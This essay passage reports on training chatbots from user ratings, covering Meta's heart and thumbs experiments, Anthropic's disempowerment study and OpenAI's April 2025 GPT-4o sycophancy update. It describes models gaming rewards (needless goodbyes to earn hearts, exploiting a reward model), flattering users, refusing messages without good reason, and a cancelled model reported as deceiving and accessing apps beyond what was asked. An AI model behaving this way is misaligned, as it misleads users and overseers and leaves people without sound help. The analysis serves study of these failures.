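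The classifier scored a message that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with how much each version had changed the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

A classifier can also predict hearts well by recognising friendly conversations, without being able to tell which of two answers to the same message is better. To test whether single ratings can teach a model to compare answers, the team took a dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs. This is encouraging, but the test left out the main difficulty. The random choice made a good label equally likely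 for every prompt, while in Meta's data some conversations attract far more hearts than others.

The language model, Llama 3 70B, then learned from three rewards, each with its own set of prompts. The helpfulness and safety rewards, both based on expert annotators' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which produced three versions of the model. For each prompt the model wrote four answers, and training favoured the one with the highest reward. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

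| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent although one person may send many.

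Meta describes the loss in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley–Terry reward has no natural zero. A drop of 0.25 points is a modest but real loss. Based on the helpfulness model's scores, it means that a typical answer from the version without hearts would beat one from the most heavily trained version about 56% of the time.

The model trained with the higher weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish. This was reward hacking, since messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

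But goodbyes can explain only a small part of the increase. If messages with "bye" stayed twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share by 2.1 percentage points would have increased hearts by about 2%, not 28%. Most of the increase probably came from tone, since the answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The live test shows that training on hearts can make real users like a chatbot more, but it doesn't show whether they got better help. The team suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should discourage unnecessary goodbyes.

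### Thumbs and continued chats in Meta's AI characters

Another Meta team decided against using such signals as direct rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These versions were developed between January 2024 and April 2025, and the public launch was in July 2024. After each release, the team collected new conversations, had annotators judge which of two replies was more engaging, retrained the reward models and trained the next version.

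Their goal was engagement, which they measured in week-long tests with randomly assigned users. They tracked breadth, roughly the share of days on which people used the characters, and depth, the amount of use among those who used them. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

The team also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as give a thumbs-up or continue the chat within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for these two signals largely agreed with the annotators' preferences. But Nie and colleagues found four problems with using such models as direct rewards:

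- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so the model of thumbs favoured long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. (OpenAI had met a similar problem with ChatGPT.)
- The ratio of positive to negative feedback differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict feedback by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
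- The models paid too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

When training compares several replies to the same message, the type of use and the earlier mood are the same for every reply, so their effects largely cancel out. A reward model that relies on them gives a weak signal rather than a misleading one. Length and flattery differ between replies, so the language model can learn to earn higher rewards by writing longer or more flattering replies.

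The team therefore took the main reward from the annotators' preferences and used the predictions for thumbs-up and continued chats only as additional scores for choosing training examples. The language model wrote several replies to a message, and the best one became an example to imitate if it scored high enough. This method exploits the reward model's errors less than reinforcement learning does, but it still selects replies with the same biases.

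Using annotators' preferences didn't prevent reward hacking either. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on conversations with internal testers did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had learned to exploit errors in the first reward model. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed below this limit and did better, but four versions are too few to establish where the limit should be.

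Even a reward that predicted engagement perfectly wouldn't necessarily measure benefit to users. Some changes were probably good for them. The model refused under 5% of their messages without good reason, down from over 20%, and followed the characters' instructions more reliably. But Meta's live tests measured only how much people used the characters, so they can't show whether use grew because the characters were better or because people found it harder to stop, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

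### Training on the latest conversations

The character project also shows why a company might want to train on user data continually. The team trained the same model twice, once with prompts from conversations with its latest version and once with prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

Reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to late September 2024 predicted 73% of the choices in its newest batch of data, but only 56–58% of those in batches from the following three months. Retraining on each new batch restored accuracy to 72–74%. Nie and colleagues infer that each batch captured somewhat different preferences, even though the annotation guidelines stayed much the same.

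Repeated training can amplify bad habits, because the new conversations contain the habits of the previous version. The team tested this with emoji. They removed emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emoji couldn't earn reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the language model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A bad habit can therefore grow from one version to the next if a company corrects only its reward model. The team now also cleans up the conversations they use as prompts.

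Selective response could add to this, because people who dislike a version may stop using the product and so stop contributing conversations or ratings to the next one. The remaining users could become more satisfied while the product suits fewer people. Meta's tests partly guard against this because they compare randomly assigned groups and would show a loss of use within a week, but they wouldn't show who had left before the test began.

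### Claude conversations that users later regretted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could lead people to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential. In typical cases, the chatbot confirms a user's belief that her colleagues are spying on her, declares her partner "toxic", or writes every message she sends to someone she is dating.

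Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential for false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for borrowed moral judgements in one in 2,100, and for actions at odds with the user's values in one in 6,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for at least one of these. These figures are rough because, although more than 95% of the classifications were within one level of a human's, the scale had only four levels.

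To see what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

They also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. Some users had sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that users regretted their actions or had adopted Claude's judgements received a lower share of thumbs-up than average. The share was still above average in conversations where users had adopted false beliefs and sometimes acted on them.

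The study compares ratings from different conversations, and nobody rated the same advice twice, so it can't show directly that satisfaction changes over time. How it identified real cases also partly determines the result. Regret was one of the signs that an action had gone wrong, and praise such as "you've opened my eyes" was one of the signs of a false belief, so it is unsurprising that ratings were low for the first group and high for the second. The most reliable conclusion is that people who don't discover an error can go on rating it highly, as the theory of raters who see only part of the work predicts.

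Selective response also makes it unclear why potentially harmful conversations get higher ratings. These conversations would get better ratings if their satisfied users were more likely to press a button, even if no more users were satisfied. The same pattern appeared within every topic, so differences between topics such as coding and relationship advice can't explain it. But people who feel that a chatbot has understood them may still be unusually willing to give it a thumbs-up. The study also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

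Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. They may also have complained less about simple failures as Claude improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback even if they hadn't become more common overall.

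Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such behaviour, then used a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers to select among them. Selecting from more answers did not clearly raise or lower the rate of disempowering ones. This preference model was therefore less of a risk than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not protect users either.

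### What the buttons let users express

Button design also determines which opinions a company can receive. When Cooper and Zafiroglu studied ChatGPT in May 2023, users could rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a comment, or say whether a regenerated answer was better, worse or the same. The comment window had checkboxes based on whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless. By May 2024, a thumbs-down opened a list of complaints to choose from, and users sometimes had to compare two answers.

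In the survey, many more people had used ChatGPT's thumbs buttons (76%) than had written a comment (29%). Of those who used the buttons, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT, compared with 26% of those who wrote comments. Commenters mostly wanted to help AI development, comment on their own use or report a fault. Few wrote mainly about social or ethical concerns.

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the interface steers people towards individual comments on performance. This is plausible, since each button applies to one answer and users can't see or discuss each other's feedback. But the survey didn't compare different interfaces, so people may have written about performance because it mattered most to them. About a fifth of respondents had shared feedback on social media or other platforms, where they could discuss it with others.

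The most important limit on measuring later satisfaction was that users couldn't change their feedback after sending it. The tenant who preferred the angry letter to her landlord couldn't withdraw her thumbs-up when the letter backfired. She could ask for a new letter and rate that, but it would probably be different, and the old rating would stay in the data.

Privacy concerns may affect which conversations get rated. Anthropic says that pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in Claude anonymously shares the full conversation with the company. Someone who has discussed a divorce or an illness may decide not to press either button, however good or bad the advice was. Ratings sent without the conversation would be less useful for training, but they could show whether people who keep their conversations private are less satisfied than those who share them.

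Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to go further and discuss with the public what chatbots should be for, since users can't raise that question by rating single answers. Such discussions wouldn't produce the millions of labelled answers that training needs, but they could help a company decide what to reward, for example whether an AI character should try to keep people talking.

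## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's character team decided against using thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users, and then published two explanations.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its second and longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI described the changes in tone as subtle and said they made the model better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes.

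Users complained immediately. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that ChatGPT praised people as geniuses and told a user who jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal that the idea "has potential". OpenAI described more serious behaviour, such as fuelling users' anger and urging them to act on impulse.

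By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't acceptable. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### How a useful signal can change the winner

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

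An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether she should leave her job to open a café, and training scores each answer $y$ by a weighted sum of rewards:

$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(y), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

One new reward predicts thumbs. Another favours answers that use what ChatGPT remembers about her, such as her old dream of owning a café.

| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Memory reward |
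|---|---|---|---|
| Frank about the risks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Misreads the question | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The total score depends on the weights.

| Weights | Frank | Flattering | Misreads the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 60% primary, 40% thumbs | **0.68** | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 80% primary, 20% memory | **0.70** | 0.56 | 0.52 |
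| 40% primary, 40% thumbs, 20% memory | 0.58 | **0.72** | 0.32 |

The thumbs reward is useful here because it pushes the answer that misreads the question well below the others. The frank answer still scores highest if either new reward is added alone, but the flattering answer scores highest if both are added, because the primary reward then has only 40% of the weight. OpenAI often tests small training changes separately before combining them, and in this example each would have looked harmless.

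A change to the reward can make the model write the flattering answer more often even if the frank answer still scores higher. Suppose the starting model writes the two answers equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1 in the formula for the best policy. With only the primary reward, the trained model would write the flattering answer 5% of the time. Adding the thumbs reward would raise this to 45%, and adding both rewards would raise it to 80%.

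### What caused the flattery

OpenAI's account is good evidence that the update as a whole made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but weak evidence about how much the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data, among other changes. To isolate the effect of the reward, OpenAI could have trained a version with every change except that one and compared it with the released version. OpenAI describes no such comparison and calls its explanation an early assessment.

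The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite, saying that several teams had examined the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The article doesn't explain how the teams reached this conclusion.

OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that such effects are hard to test because a company would have to invent test users who cover all the ways people use ChatGPT.

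The late-March version that OpenAI restored gives a further reason for doubt. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the March version. OpenAI kept it anyway because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic.

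However, earlier versions may have learned from users' feedback in other ways. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. OpenAI's release notes from August 2024 also mention experiments with new methods based on user feedback.

OpenAI's explanation is still plausible, because other experiments have also linked training on users' ratings to sycophancy. When Kirk and colleagues trained a model on the PRISM ratings, for example, it became more sycophantic. But we can't tell from those experiments how much of ChatGPT's flattery in April came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

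### Why the checks didn't stop it

OpenAI ran four main kinds of check before the release.

| Check | Result | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts | Generally good | Worse performance in areas such as maths, coding and chat | Sycophancy, which no launch test measured |
| Safety evaluations | Good enough to proceed | Help for malicious users, or bad answers about suicide and health | Harm from agreeing with a well-meaning user |
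| A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version | Users liked it | Average changes in ratings, choices and use | Whether people liked the answers for good reasons |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that something was slightly off | Problems that nobody had thought to measure | How common or harmful a problem was |

The A/B test was the least independent of these checks because it measured users' thumbs ratings and preferences, and training had just rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to exploit a liking for flattery would be expected to do well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. The April version stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Picking the most popular version optimises for approval, so approval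 influenced the model both in training and in the choice of which version to release.

An average can also hide harm to a minority. If 97% of users become 1 point more satisfied and 3% become 20 points less satisfied, the average still rises by 0.37 points.

The two accounts differ on how clearly staff warned about the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and three employees said this team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the managers who approved the release overruled a fairly specific warning. OpenAI says it went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong decision.

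Users in the test liked a version that the public then ridiculed. The loudest critics may not have been typical users, and people may also have noticed the flattery only when they saw that ChatGPT praised everyone's ideas. The complaints don't show that most users changed their minds about the answers they had liked, and OpenAI hasn't said that average ratings fell after the release.

### Flawed training or flawed testing

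In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, Willison (2025) treats the episode mainly as a failure of testing. He thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B results over the judgment of people who had tried the model.

One expert quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that fully solving sycophancy would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models. Lambert thinks the problem arose because OpenAI made its training more complicated faster than it improved its tests, and because the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably too easy to exploit. Lambert argues that a model trained on several rewards will improve whichever is easiest to raise.

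The café example shows why this is often right, though it is too strong as a general rule because the weights matter too. Suppose that adding praise raises the thumbs reward from 0.5 to 0.9, while more careful reasoning raises the primary reward only from 0.80 to 0.82. With equal weights, adding praise increases the total reward 20 times as much as reasoning more carefully.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught this update, since users noticed the problem within a day. Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022. But a test can only reject a bad model, and the developer still has to find a reward that produces a better one. Tests can also miss behaviour that only a few users trigger, as standard sycophancy tests did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

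Lambert also rejects the theory that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT flattering to keep people using it. People who train models' behaviour at several companies told Lambert that they weren't thinking about retention. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team by April 2025. Both reports may be true, because a company can select for retention when it chooses between versions, even if nobody thought about retention while training them.

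### Long-term satisfaction and return visits

In its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities. In the second, OpenAI promised to:

- treat deception, unreliability and problems of personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good;
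- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release;
- explain the known limitations of each update.

OpenAI's promise about long-term satisfaction concerns the reward itself, while most of its other promises concern testing. It is also the hardest to check, because OpenAI didn't say how it would measure long-term satisfaction. It could, for example, ask people again about advice they received earlier, or count how many keep their subscriptions, and these measures could favour different answers.

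In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It said it cares less about how long people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came for. But it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

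Measuring return visits would not have led OpenAI to stop the April update, since users of that version were more likely to come back. Return visits are also a doubtful sign that users benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that it caused the problems, but a company still can't assume that its most frequent users are the ones it helps most.

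The August statement also set a rule that doesn't depend on ratings. If a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think it through instead of giving her an answer. A user who wants an answer might rate this lower, so OpenAI was putting its own view of good advice ahead of what she might prefer at that moment.

Commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal to increase daily users by 5% by year's end.

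### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

That safer version was GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* (roughly, "An era is ending") reports OpenAI's own figures. In tests designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

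OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, and many people disliked the change. Some told OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. These customers got back the model as it had been before GPT-5, not the April update, which had lasted only a few days.

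The users who asked for GPT-4o back were stating a preference, and in some ways a better-informed one than a thumbs-up, because they knew the model well from long use and had tried its replacement. OpenAI (2026) says that they preferred its warmth and conversational style, and that some needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas to a new model. Someone who writes better stories with a warm assistant has a good reason to want it back, even if it is too agreeable when she describes her quarrels.

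But people's attachment to GPT-4o doesn't show that it was good for them. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial showed that people can come to want an AI more while liking it less. The people who complained were also self-selected, since those who were glad to be rid of GPT-4o had little reason to write to OpenAI.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure probably understates its popularity among people who could choose it, because The Decoder reports that OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% would still be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI says that feedback from these users shaped the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. These settings let people have a warm chatbot without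 making it the default for everyone, but they don't ensure that it will disagree when it should.

### Whether behaviour now blocks releases

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked it to do, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI cancelled the release even though the model was expected to be much better at working without human help, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

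This is strong evidence that bad behaviour can now stop a release at OpenAI, as the company promised in 2025. OpenAI also starts its checks earlier now. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model before the cancelled one, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also places alignment tests at this stage.

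The cancellation is weaker evidence about sycophancy, which Jain didn't give as a reason. It is also easier to reject a model for deception or unauthorised actions, because a model that opens an app without permission has clearly broken a rule. Flattery is a matter of degree, and users may prefer the more flattering version.

OpenAI still makes smaller changes to tone based on what users say they like. In March 2026, it released a version of GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer caveats and said the change directly reflected user feedback. Two weeks later, it released another update to reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which can tempt people to continue a conversation. OpenAI did not explain in the release notes why the model had been using these phrases.
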